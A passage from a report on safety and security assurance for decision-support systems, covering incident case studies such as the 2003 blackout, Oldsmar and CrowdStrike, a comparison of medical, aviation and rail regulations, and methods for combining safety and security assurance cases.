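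General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, took weeks to trace the failure to a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act at almost the same moment. This finding is better evidence of an accident than finding no trace of an intruder would be, because it explains how the software could stall without one.

The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators could have done this without knowing why their alarms had stopped, but they needed to know that the alarms had stopped and that the lines were in trouble.

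### The Oldsmar water plant

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly saw the mouse pointer move across the screen on its own. The setting for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic but is caustic in large amounts, rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back. Three days later, county sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced that an intruder had used the plant's remote-access software.

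The story of an attack was plausible because the plant's computers shared a password for remote access and supervisors connected with the same software. The operator had noticed an earlier connection that morning and assumed it was a supervisor. Federal agencies warned other water plants, and Oldsmar became a standard example of an attack on public infrastructure.

Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, called it a "non-event" in 2023 and said the employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI said its investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion. An investigation can fail to confirm a real intrusion if the records are poor, so this doesn't establish that the employee made a mistake. But it leaves little support for the original account beyond what one person saw.

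The hazard was the same whether a careless operator or an intruder made the change, because the control software accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. Officials said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change. A limit on the setting would have stopped both the operator and an intruder who could use only the normal controls, although an intruder with deeper access might have removed it.

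### A security update that stopped hospitals and airlines

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which many organisations used to detect attacks, crashed Windows computers around the world. The computers often crashed again when they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The outage looked like a cyberattack.

CrowdStrike had sent out a file with new detection rules at 4:09 a.m. Universal Time. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules required 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it looked in the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected about 8.5 million computers by then, and staff had to repair many of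 them by hand.

The cause of this incident is no longer disputed, since anyone with an affected computer could examine the file and the crash. But the company's early assurance that there had been no attack did not mean hospitals were safe, because criminals soon sent out fake repair tools. A hospital that installed the first fix it received by email could have turned an accident into an intrusion.

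Security programs need deep access to a computer to detect attackers and frequent updates to recognise new methods of attack. This combination also allows a faulty file to disable millions of computers within minutes, and an attacker who took over the update channel could do similar damage. CrowdStrike could have limited the harm from either cause by sending the file to a small group of computers first and watching for crashes.

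### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

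A cluster like this is weaker evidence of a common cause than it may seem. Suppose outages of this size happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in any particular week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. The Washington alerts are much stronger evidence of a common cause. About ten resolution advisories came in one morning in an area that normally has fewer than three a month, and almost all the recorded messages reported the same altitude for the intruder.

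Some outages may still have an indirect link to attackers. AI has found many software flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers exploit them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The other outages had no similar official explanation, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage.

Waiting to patch leaves a flaw open to attackers, but patching in a hurry can stop a system that people depend on. A hospital can reduce both risks by first installing the patch on a spare copy of its dosing software and checking the results on known cases before it updates the rest. This delays the patch by hours rather than weeks. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the hospital might disconnect the software from outside networks during the test.

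### Acting before the cause is known

When a decision-support system behaves strangely, the first response has to protect people, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Staff should stop relying on the suspect output, tell its other users, and switch to an independent source. At FirstEnergy, this would have meant telling the operators that the servers had failed and having them check the lines by phone. At Oldsmar, the operator took the most urgent step by restoring the normal setting.

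The Washington crews had a harder choice, because ignoring a resolution advisory could be fatal if the other aircraft was real. They were right to obey. Controllers could respond better, since they knew that crews were reporting the same invisible intruder in the same place. If traffic and weather allowed, controllers could have sent arrivals along a different path or to a different runway, which would have helped whether the cause was a drone, a faulty transmitter or an attacker.

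Restarting the system is a common first step, but it can erase evidence from the computer's memory and doesn't always solve the problem, as FirstEnergy's IT staff discovered. Suppose a hospital's dosing software has produced an absurd dose, and the staff have 50 more doses to prepare. If the problem survives a restart, the software will cause two serious errors that nobody catches. If the staff calculate the doses by hand, they will make one serious error per 1,000 doses, or an average of 0.05 errors in 50 doses. Calculating by hand is then safer if the chance that the restart fails to solve the problem is above 2.5% (0.05 / 2). The staff don't have to decide whether an attacker is involved, because a persistent fault would be just as dangerous.

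The hospital should preserve the evidence as soon as patients are safe. If it has a spare computer with a trusted copy of the software, it can use that and leave the original for investigators. The spare should not automatically copy the original's current state, because it might copy the problem too, as FirstEnergy's backup server did. Staff should get any emergency fix directly from the supplier through a channel they already trust.

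Officials can also wait for evidence before publicly naming a cause. The sheriff in Oldsmar could have said that a dangerous setting had appeared and that investigators were checking for an intrusion. Other plants could still have limited their settings and secured their remote access.

Different records would have helped investigators in each case:

| Incident | Main question about the cause | Most useful records |
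|---|---|---|
| Washington alerts | Did the counter-drone system create the ghost aircraft? | The system's activation times and settings, and recordings from nearby radio receivers |
| 2003 blackout | Did the alarm software stall by itself? | The state of the program when it stalled, and a log of access to the servers |
| Oldsmar | Did the command come from the plant's own keyboard or a remote connection? | The source of each command, and remote-access logs with a separate account for each person |
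| CrowdStrike | Was the file a mistake or a malicious update? | Crash reports, the file itself, and a record of who wrote and released it |
| November 2026 outages | Did a patch, another fault or an intruder cause each outage? | The time of every change to the system, and access logs from before the outage |

The Washington equipment may well have kept a log, but neither the Navy nor the Secret Service has published one. FirstEnergy's case was harder to investigate because the failure that stopped the alarms also stopped the event-logging software. An organisation therefore needs to store copies of important logs on a separate computer that the monitored system can't alter. The clocks on different systems also have to agree, or investigators may put the events in the wrong order.

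Longo and colleagues propose that aircraft with the collision-avoidance system broadcast the intruder's position, distance and altitude in every kind of encounter, for traffic advisories as well as resolution advisories. Investigators would then have more data, and controllers could start looking for a transmitter during the alerts.

Even good logs may not show why people acted as they did. An activation record from the Washington site could show that the equipment was transmitting at 9 a.m. on 1 March, and at what settings. If its operators exceeded the agreed limits, investigators would have to ask them and read their orders to find out why.

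## What regulators and standards require

Most rules that affect decision-support systems call for some analysis of accidents and some analysis of attacks. They differ more in whether anyone has to connect the two analyses.

### Two risk assessments for medical devices

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, reissued on 3 February 2026, is the main US text on secure medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers carry out a safety risk assessment and "a separate, accompanying security risk assessment". The safety assessment follows the international standard ISO 14971 and covers the severity and probability of harm. The security assessment starts from a threat model and covers exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness.

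The FDA suggests that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile in their threat models and assume that an adversary can alter, drop or replay messages on them. A manufacturer who followed this advice would have to consider altered glucose readings in a device that receives readings over such a network.

How much security work a device needs depends on its connections as well as its function. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little. If the same thermometer supplies readings to a system that controls treatment, the manufacturer should do much more. The FDA also warns that a device with a small software risk can have a large cybersecurity risk, and vice versa.

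Two recommendations link the security and safety assessments. Manufacturers should explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, and check that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create the other. A password on a drug pump, for example, can keep out an intruder but also delay a nurse in an emergency.

The guidance is not binding, but a law in force since March 2023 covers some of the same subjects. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components. The FDA doesn't generally ask for a structured safety case, although its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends one.

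The rules specific to AI are less settled. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should address. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

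The FDA (2026) had issued only a discussion paper on generative AI, published on 18 August. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither scale measures how easily an attacker could cause the wrong output.

### A treatment adviser that is not a device

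All of this applies only to software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a stream of glucose readings.
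2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. It is exempt as long as the doctor can also review the basis for the recommendations.

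Suppose a patient with failing kidneys has a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, which is dangerously high. Someone with access to the laboratory results changes the recorded value to 3.1, which is low. A decision-support tool then recommends fluids with added potassium. It shows the doctor the value of 3.1, the guideline it used and how the two match. The doctor checks the reasoning, finds it correct and orders the fluid, which could stop the patient's heart. A clerical error that swapped two patients' results could cause the same harm.

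The tool meets all four criteria throughout. The fourth protects patients from bad reasoning, but it doesn't help here because the doctor and the tool both rely on the same false number. The FDA recommends that exempt software tell users about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, but a potassium level of 3.1 is common in hospital patients, so there would be no obvious reason for the tool to flag it.

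Because the tool isn't a device, its developer doesn't have to send the FDA a safety assessment, a threat model or a list of software components. The hospital still has to protect its records under other laws, and the laboratory's analyser is itself a device. But the FDA doesn't check whether the tool verifies the source of a result or who can edit the tool's rules.

Small changes in a tool's function can move it across the line:

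- Software that recommends one specific antibiotic to a doctor goes beyond offering options. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.
- Software that checks glucose readings from a continuous monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor of low blood sugar is a device, because it analyses a pattern and supports urgent decisions.
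- Software that calculates insulin doses for a patient is a device, because the user isn't a health professional and the decision is urgent.

These distinctions make some sense for accidents. The FDA argues that automation bias increases when people have little time, so urgent advice needs more oversight. (Its only cited source for this is a 2004 conference paper.) But having time to review the advice gives much less protection against an attacker who can alter the evidence the doctor reviews. The FDA itself observes that software risk and cybersecurity risk can diverge, yet the exemption does not depend on a tool's exposure to attack.

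There are arguments for not regulating such tools. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 version said it added conditions with no clear basis in the law and held back useful software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the future rules on generative AI to leave out exempt software as well. The law also lets the health secretary, after notice and a comment period, bring a type of software back under device regulation if it would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

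Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating these models like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### The same tool in England and the European Union

In England, the fluid adviser would need a safety case whether or not it was a medical device. Two NHS standards apply to health IT systems in general, DCB0129 to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. In their 2018 editions, both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinician responsible for the safety work.

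Organisations that handle NHS patient data complete a separate process for security, the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, which is a yearly assessment of how they protect data and systems. A good assessment shows, for example, that a hospital controls access to its network, but gives little indication of what a false potassium result would do to a patient. The safety standards define hazards broadly enough to include deliberate causes, but they don't require a threat model. A hospital could therefore complete both the safety and security processes without anyone examining the risk of an altered test result.

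The fluid adviser would probably count as a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and covers software that provides information for treatment decisions. The regulation requires developers to manage risks, including information security risks, throughout the software's life and to protect against unauthorised access that could stop the device from working as intended. These requirements connect safety and security in principle, but the regulation doesn't require developers to analyse the two together.

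Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and also to attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. It lists data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail as examples of such attempts. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though the second category seems broad enough to cover it.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, it proposed regulating such AI mainly through the medical device rules instead. Manufacturers therefore need to check which amendments have become law before planning around the original date.

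### Aircraft, trains and industrial plants

Aviation has long had detailed safety standards and added separate ones for security. European certification rules for large aircraft require that a failure with catastrophic effects be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. Another rule requires protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft. Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following the standard ED-202A, known in the United States as DO-326A.

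The safety and security processes use the same severity scale. If the safety engineers classify a false instruction to descend as catastrophic, the security engineers classify an attack that produces it the same way. The security engineers don't have to show that such an attack happens less than once in a billion hours. The security process doesn't cover the jamming of satellite navigation, because European guidance excludes electromagnetic jamming from its definition of the interactions to be assessed.

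The EU's Part-IS rules require organisations such as airlines, manufacturers and air traffic control providers to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, and to report serious incidents and vulnerabilities. The rules took effect in two stages, on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. They help with risks that remain after certification, such as an airline loading a corrupted navigation database into an aircraft that met every design standard.

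British regulators have gone further in combining safety and security analysis, though mostly through guidance. The second version of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety and Security of Cloud Computing* (1 October 2026) covers aerospace operational systems that rely partly on cloud services. It recommends "co-engineering" of safety and security and explains how established security frameworks fit into this approach.

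Railway operators have a legal duty to manage safety risks. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from the British government security agency NPSA, points out that a security weakness can create a safety hazard, so failing to secure a system might breach safety law. The code is voluntary, but it cites standards with firmer requirements. EN 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. EN 50129, for railway signalling, requires the safety case to explain how the system resists security threats that could affect its safety functions.

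The most specific link between safety and security is in the Department for Transport's *Guidance on Rail Rolling Stock Procurement Specifications* (2026), which covers the purchase of passenger trains. The department keeps security assurance separate from safety assurance but asks suppliers to trace each security-related hazard through the whole argument. For a false speed reading on a driver's display, for example, the supplier would list the hazard's number, the attacks that could cause it, the controls against them and the test results for each control. A reviewer could then see if a hazard had no control or a control had no test.

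The department also wants suppliers to minimise exposure to corrupted inputs that cause undesirable outputs without a full malfunction. Such outputs are the main danger in decision support, since a display can work perfectly and still mislead the driver. The guidance isn't law, but buyers can make its requirements binding by writing them into a contract.

For factories, power stations and similar plants, IEC TR 63069 (2019) explains how to use the main safety standard, IEC 61508, together with the main series on industrial security, IEC 62443. It advises engineers to protect safety functions from attack, protect security functions from the effects of safety measures, and make sure the two are compatible. It is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements.

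In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and several partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. They recommend human oversight and a safe way to continue if the AI fails, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. Even when this advice is followed, an alarm summary could influence an operator's safety decisions, so wrong summaries still need to be examined.

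### The rules compared

The entries for England, the EU, aircraft certification and industrial plants describe the editions and dates shown, which later amendments may have changed.

| Text | Status | Safety | Security | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, device cybersecurity | Final guidance, February 2026; law requires parts of it for cyber devices | Risk assessment | Separate risk assessment and threat model | Method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment |
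| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025; not final in October 2026 | Risk assessment | Threats specific to AI | Relies on the cybersecurity guidance |
| FDA, exempt decision support | Final guidance, January 2026 | Clinician can review the basis for the advice | None | None |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory NHS standards, 2018 editions | Safety case | Separate toolkit | No explicit method |
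| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law, applied since May 2021 | Risk management | Protection against unauthorised access | Security is part of risk management |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; original date for medical devices August 2027, postponement proposed | Resilience to errors and faults | Resilience to attacks | Same article, but no joint method |
| European aircraft certification | Binding rules with supporting standards | Assessment with probability targets | Separate security process | Shared scale of severity |
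| Part-IS | Law, fully applicable since February 2026 | Existing safety management | Information-security management | Covers security risks that could affect safety |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority, cloud systems | Guidance, October 2026 | Assurance | Assurance | Co-engineering |
| Department for Transport, trains | Guidance, March 2026; contracts can make it binding | Safety case | Cyber security case | Each hazard traced to controls and tests |
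| NPSA, rail code | Voluntary | Safety case | Analysis of threats to safety | Safety case must consider security |
| IEC TR 63069 | Technical report, 2019 | IEC 61508 | IEC 62443 | Principles for using both |
| AI in operational technology | Guidance, December 2025 | Human oversight and safe fallback | Security throughout the AI's life | General principles |

The documents that link safety and security most firmly tend to be non-binding. Even a binding rule is limited evidence about actual products. Public summaries for most machine-learning devices, for example, mention no adequate security assessment, although the manufacturers may have done one.

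### Why regulators keep two tracks

The FDA gives two reasons for assessing safety and security separately. A security assessment covers some harms that a safety assessment leaves out, such as damage to a company's reputation. The two assessments also measure risk differently, because the FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling. The agency's position is close to Johnson and Kelly's in the dispute over whether attacks have probabilities.

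The NPSA code supports closer integration of safety and security but describes practical difficulties. Safety engineers may lack the skills to judge an attack. Threats change faster than most safety processes can handle. A list of threats and defences could help an attacker find the remaining weaknesses, so a combined analysis needs more secrecy than safety engineers are used to. For example, an airline's safety staff benefit from sharing reports widely, but publishing details of an unpatched flaw could put passengers at risk.

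Critics of separating safety from security reply that a safety case that omits security leaves out some causes of the accidents it is supposed to prevent. The NPSA writes on its web page *Security-informed safety* (2023) that "If it's not secure, it's not safe". In its rail code, it calls such a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing".

The two positions are compatible if both tracks start from one list of hazards. The developer of the fluid adviser could have one team study laboratory mix-ups and another study intruders, as long as both teams had to explain how they prevent advice based on a false potassium level.

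A security risk is hard to transfer into a safety assessment that uses probabilities. Suppose a company accepts a potentially fatal hazard only if it arises in fewer than one in a million uses, and its security team rates an attack as "difficult". If the company's procedure converts "difficult" into "less than one in a million", the attack passes the safety test based on a number that nobody measured. The FDA leaves the conversion method to the manufacturer, but it offers a safer option, which is to assume the worst case for exploitability and add suitable controls. This could lead to controls against attacks that would never happen, but it avoids presenting a guess as a failure rate.

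The two tracks can also conflict over how quickly to install a security patch. The Department for Transport addresses this with a board chaired by the customer, with members from the supplier, the maintainer and the safety assessor. The board must approve any security update that affects a safety function. This should prevent hasty changes, but the customer would need to agree in advance how quickly the board must meet when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and how the train should operate in the meantime.

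## Ways to structure an assurance case for safety and security together

Rules that require both a safety analysis and a security analysis usually leave developers to combine them. Developers can revise an existing safety case to cover attacks. They can also keep two cases and have the teams exchange information at fixed points in the project, or have the teams work separately and write down only what each case needs from the other.

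A drug pump illustrates the differences. The pump warns a nurse who programs a rate above the drug's limit. It takes the limits from a drug library, which the pharmacy sends to all the hospital's pumps over the network. If a limit in the library is too high, the nurse gets no warning about unsafe rates below it, whether a pharmacist mistyped the limit or an intruder changed it.

### One safety case revised for security

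For each claim in their outline safety case for a device such as a drug pump, Bloomfield and colleagues decide whether the possibility of an attack changes the claim, the argument or the evidence. The top claim, that the device does its job acceptably in the hospital, must be true both now and in the future.

| Claim in the safety case | Change to the claim | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
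| The device works acceptably in use | New claims: it keeps sensitive information confidential, and it doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems | A threat model, and possibly a claim about recovery from attacks |
| It will stay acceptable in the future | Covers malicious events as well as accidental ones | Ways to detect attacks and respond to them |
| The hospital has configured it correctly | None | Independent checks, and limits on who can change settings |
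| Users have the right training | None | Security awareness |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one | None | Closer scrutiny of the supply chain |
| The device has the required safety properties | Covers security properties too | Evidence that security functions don't interfere with safety functions |
| The developer has dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Covers the whole life cycle and every organisation involved | An analysis of threats to the evidence itself |
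| The design reduces risks in deployment | Covers security controls | Changes to how people operate the device |

The claims about configuration, training and the supply chain keep their wording but need stronger evidence. The pharmacist who edits the drug library may only need to reread it to catch typing errors, but a second person has to check the changes to stop a dishonest pharmacist or someone with a stolen password. Bloomfield and colleagues match such claims to entries in a NIST catalogue of security controls, so that the same controls can support the safety argument and show compliance with a security standard.

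If nobody is trying to deceive the hospital, a matching version number is reasonable evidence that it received the software the manufacturer tested. But an attacker can copy a version number, so the hospital should check the manufacturer's digital signature instead. Even a valid signature doesn't rule out tampering before the manufacturer signed the software.

Safety cases rarely deal with confidentiality, but leaked information can make an attack easier. Bloomfield and colleagues include details of the product, the project and the programming tools in such information. The claim about the future also becomes harder to support, because attackers improve while the device stays the same. A pump might work mechanically for 15 years, but if the manufacturer stops issuing security patches after eight, the hospital needs a plan for the other seven.

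The most unusual addition concerns trust in the evidence. Safety standards already ask developers to justify their confidence in the tools they use to build and test software. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a compromised tool could insert malicious code or omit a finding. Developers often check a testing tool by running it on software with known defects. This check reveals a broken tool, but an attacker could program a tool to report the known defects and hide another.

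Their example is a skeleton, not a case for a real product. They conclude that a significant part of a revised case has to address security explicitly, and they expect it to be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Their accompanying risk assessment method draws on consultancy work on large infrastructure systems. In 2013 they were refining the approach by applying it to a realistic system.

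### Finding the claims that an attacker can break

*Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada, gives a more detailed procedure for revising a case. The group had earlier written an assurance case for car software updates that gave safety and security equal status. It helped them find a vulnerability, but they came to doubt the approach. They now ask whether they can protect a system's safety from malicious acts without a general security analysis.

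They demonstrate the procedure on a fast-food coffee cup to show that it isn't limited to software. Starting at the top of the cup's safety case, they mark each assumption or claim that may fail if someone intends harm, such as the assumption that the cup contains no toxic material. Further down, the case includes three claims about storage before use that depend on people doing the right thing: that the cups are safe from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, that the packages carry storage instructions, and that someone checks the storage weekly.

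Bandur and colleagues warn against the obvious fix, which is to add claims that the store has restricted access, that the packages resist tampering and that the people with access have been vetted. They say this creates small silos within the case, with safety claims next to security claims that partly duplicate them. Engineers are then less likely to notice how the two interact.

They therefore rewrite the claims to cover both causes. In the new weekly check, at least two people look for damage or tampering and record their names in a log that nobody can alter. For the drug pump, "a pharmacist checks the library before sending it" could become "two pharmacists check the library, and a pump accepts it only with the pharmacy's digital signature". The signature check would also catch a file damaged by accident during transmission.

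The method works only as well as the original case. If the engineers never wrote down that they were relying on the hospital network, nobody can mark that assumption as doubtful. Bandur and colleagues say the procedure isn't a full security analysis and leave a comparison with their earlier approach to future work.

### Confirmation bias

People revising their own safety case may look mainly for reasons it still holds. A common remedy is to write down "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and then try to resolve them. For the pump, a defeater might be that one stolen password gives access to both the library and the signing key.

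Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, mostly about safety. All 19 had used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One said that when their organisation first used defeaters, it found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, of which about 12 were hard to fix.

The participants also said that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, and that readers unfamiliar with the method may take a long list of resolved doubts as a sign of a bad product. Some researchers propose measuring confidence by the number of defeaters resolved, but the wording of the defeaters can distort the count. A team that has resolved 18 out of 20 could split one of the 18 into ten smaller ones and report 27 out of 29 without making the pump any safer.

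Security specialists are well placed to write defeaters because they are used to looking for ways around a control. If they come from outside the project, they also have less reason to defend the original argument. However, they may need help from safety engineers to see which failures would hurt a patient.

### Separate cases with fixed points of exchange

Johnson and Kelly argue that safety and security teams should keep their own processes and exchange information at agreed "synchronisation points". They call this independent co-assurance, and their method is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF).

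Johnson and Kelly object to full unification mostly on practical grounds. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members can't attend every joint meeting. Joint workshops also depend on everyone present being competent to do the task, and a specialist in one field may be overconfident about the other. Johnson and Kelly also reject a single scale for both kinds of risk because it would discard too much information about uncertainty.

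SSAF gives the two cases a common outline. Johnson and Kelly took a set of principles for software safety and rewrote them for security:

- Engineers define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities.
- They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into details.
- The software meets the requirements.
- Engineers identify and mitigate any vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces.
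- The confidence they establish in all this is in proportion to the software's contribution to the system's risk.

*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) turns the framework into five steps. The teams agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points. Each team then plans its own process and builds its own argument. Next, the teams link related items in the two analyses and update the links as the system changes.

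For the drug pump, the safety team might list the hazard "no warning for a dangerous rate", and the security team might list the vulnerability "pumps accept unsigned libraries". The teams link the two so that if someone later publishes an exploit for the vulnerability, the safety team knows which hazard to reassess. A vulnerability that exposes only the staff rota isn't linked to any hazard, so the safety team has nothing to reassess.

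A missing link can do harm because the safety team gets no alert. With 200 vulnerabilities and 30 hazards, there are 6,000 possible pairs, too many to discuss one by one. The teams must use expert judgement to decide which pairs matter, but neither has all the expertise.

Johnson therefore adds a second argument about organisational matters such as skills, communication and responsibility. If nobody on the security team knows what the drug limits are for, the teams may overlook the link between unsigned libraries and missing warnings, however well their software stores links. Johnson also acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how many synchronisation points a project needs and what information the teams should exchange.

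Johnson tested only parts of the framework, using case studies. One compared the British nuclear regulator's principles for assessing safety with those for assessing security. Johnson concludes only that the approach has "some utility" for modelling links between the two fields and finding organisational gaps.

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) applies the framework to a safety standard and a security standard using a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities. Practitioners tend to distrust numerical methods for assurance cases. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of them and only two had used one on a real system. Diemert and colleagues also cite researchers who tried to reproduce published examples of such methods, mostly without success.

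SSAF has nevertheless influenced professional guidance. In March 2025, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British-based network of engineers, published *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*, which uses SSAF to structure a joint argument. It also extends a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). That code sets out shared principles but offers little help with writing a case. The page of the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* describes further guidance, still in development, on evaluating risks that involve both safety and security. According to Johnson, the group had earlier listed as open questions how far the safety and security cases should be separate and who is responsible for checking the security aspects of safety.

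### Separate cases with a stated interface

Teams can also write their cases almost independently if they state what each case requires of the other. Suppose the pump's safety case assumes that only authorised pharmacists can change the drug library, but the security case shows that nobody outside the hospital can reach the library server. Each argument may be sound by itself, but neither covers a visitor who uses a pharmacist's unlocked computer.

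To close this gap, the teams need to agree on the exact wording of the assumption and the attackers it covers. They also need to name the claim in the security case that supports it, and decide who must tell the other team if that claim stops being true. The British Department for Transport asks train suppliers to trace each security-related hazard to its controls and tests, and any supplier that does this has already done much of this work.

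The available studies suggest that safety and security cases are commonly developed separately, but that a clear interface between them may not be common. In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, 16 of the 19 participants had worked on cases mainly about safety and four on cases mainly about security. Eleven had experience with cases that combined several qualities, such as safety, reliability and compliance. Only two specifically described a case that combined safety and security, and one of them had a bad experience with it. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, so these numbers may not be typical.

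Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed safety practitioners online in 2017 and received 124 full or partial responses. Respondents agreed that safety and security engineers rarely interact when they define requirements or assure a system, and that this lack of collaboration harms safety work. Only four said they were familiar with methods for assessing security threats. Respondents chose whether to take part, and practice may have improved since, because the survey predates many of today's rules.

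Even within security, teams may not combine their evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) found that companies mostly handled security evidence team by team, without a framework for the whole organisation. The difficulties were more organisational than technical. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) cites interview findings that companies had often added security tasks to people's existing jobs without adequate training. If nobody has an overview of the security evidence, the safety team can't easily find out whether its assumptions still hold.

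Mohamad also describes an attempt to create a link at a large medical device manufacturer. The researchers adapted a method they had developed for writing security cases for cars, and added relevant information from the safety team's risk matrix to the security case. They also proposed a new role in the development process and extra criteria for deciding when a piece of work is finished. With such a link, security engineers could see which attacks might injure a patient, but safety engineers would still need to hear when a security control fails.

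A stated interface is probably the cheapest option for a company that already has two established teams, but each team writes its assumptions before it knows what the other will find. In SSAF, the teams can correct a wrong assumption at the next synchronisation point, whereas with only a written interface it may remain until someone reviews both cases together.

### When a security control makes the system less safe

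Whichever structure the developers choose, some controls will help security and harm safety, or the reverse. A log-in on the drug pump, for example, could delay a nurse in an emergency.

The designers can reduce this conflict by controlling access to each of the pump's functions separately. Anyone at the bedside can stop the pump with a button, but raising a drug limit requires a log-in. The case would then contain one claim that a nurse can stop the pump within, say, five seconds, and another that nobody can raise a limit without authorisation. A timed simulation can test the first claim, and an attempted break-in can test the second. A malicious visitor could still use the button to interrupt treatment, so the pump should sound an alarm when it stops, and nobody should be able to stop it over the network.

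Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches can come out before a team finishes one full joint analysis of safety and security. If a patch for the pump arrives every four weeks and a complete safety review takes six, then after a year 13 patches have arrived but the team has reviewed only eight. The hospital then runs either out-of-date software that the assurance case covers or newer software that it doesn't.

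The team could catch up by working out in advance which claims each type of change affects. If ten of the 13 patches change only the network software, and the team has good evidence that this software can't alter the drug limits, three days of tests may be enough for each. Those ten would take six working weeks and the other three 18, for a total of 24. But any patch that changes the barrier between the network software and the drug limits needs a full review, because the shorter tests depend on that barrier.

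Updating an assurance case is the best answer to the objection that new threats make it obsolete. BSI (2025), the British standards body, advises organisations to assess the existing case when they upgrade or maintain a system. It also seems wise to review the case between upgrades when, for example, a new attack is published or a supplier decides to end support. Six of the participants interviewed by Diemert and colleagues said that one reason to write an assurance case is to have a "live" case that is updated as the system changes.

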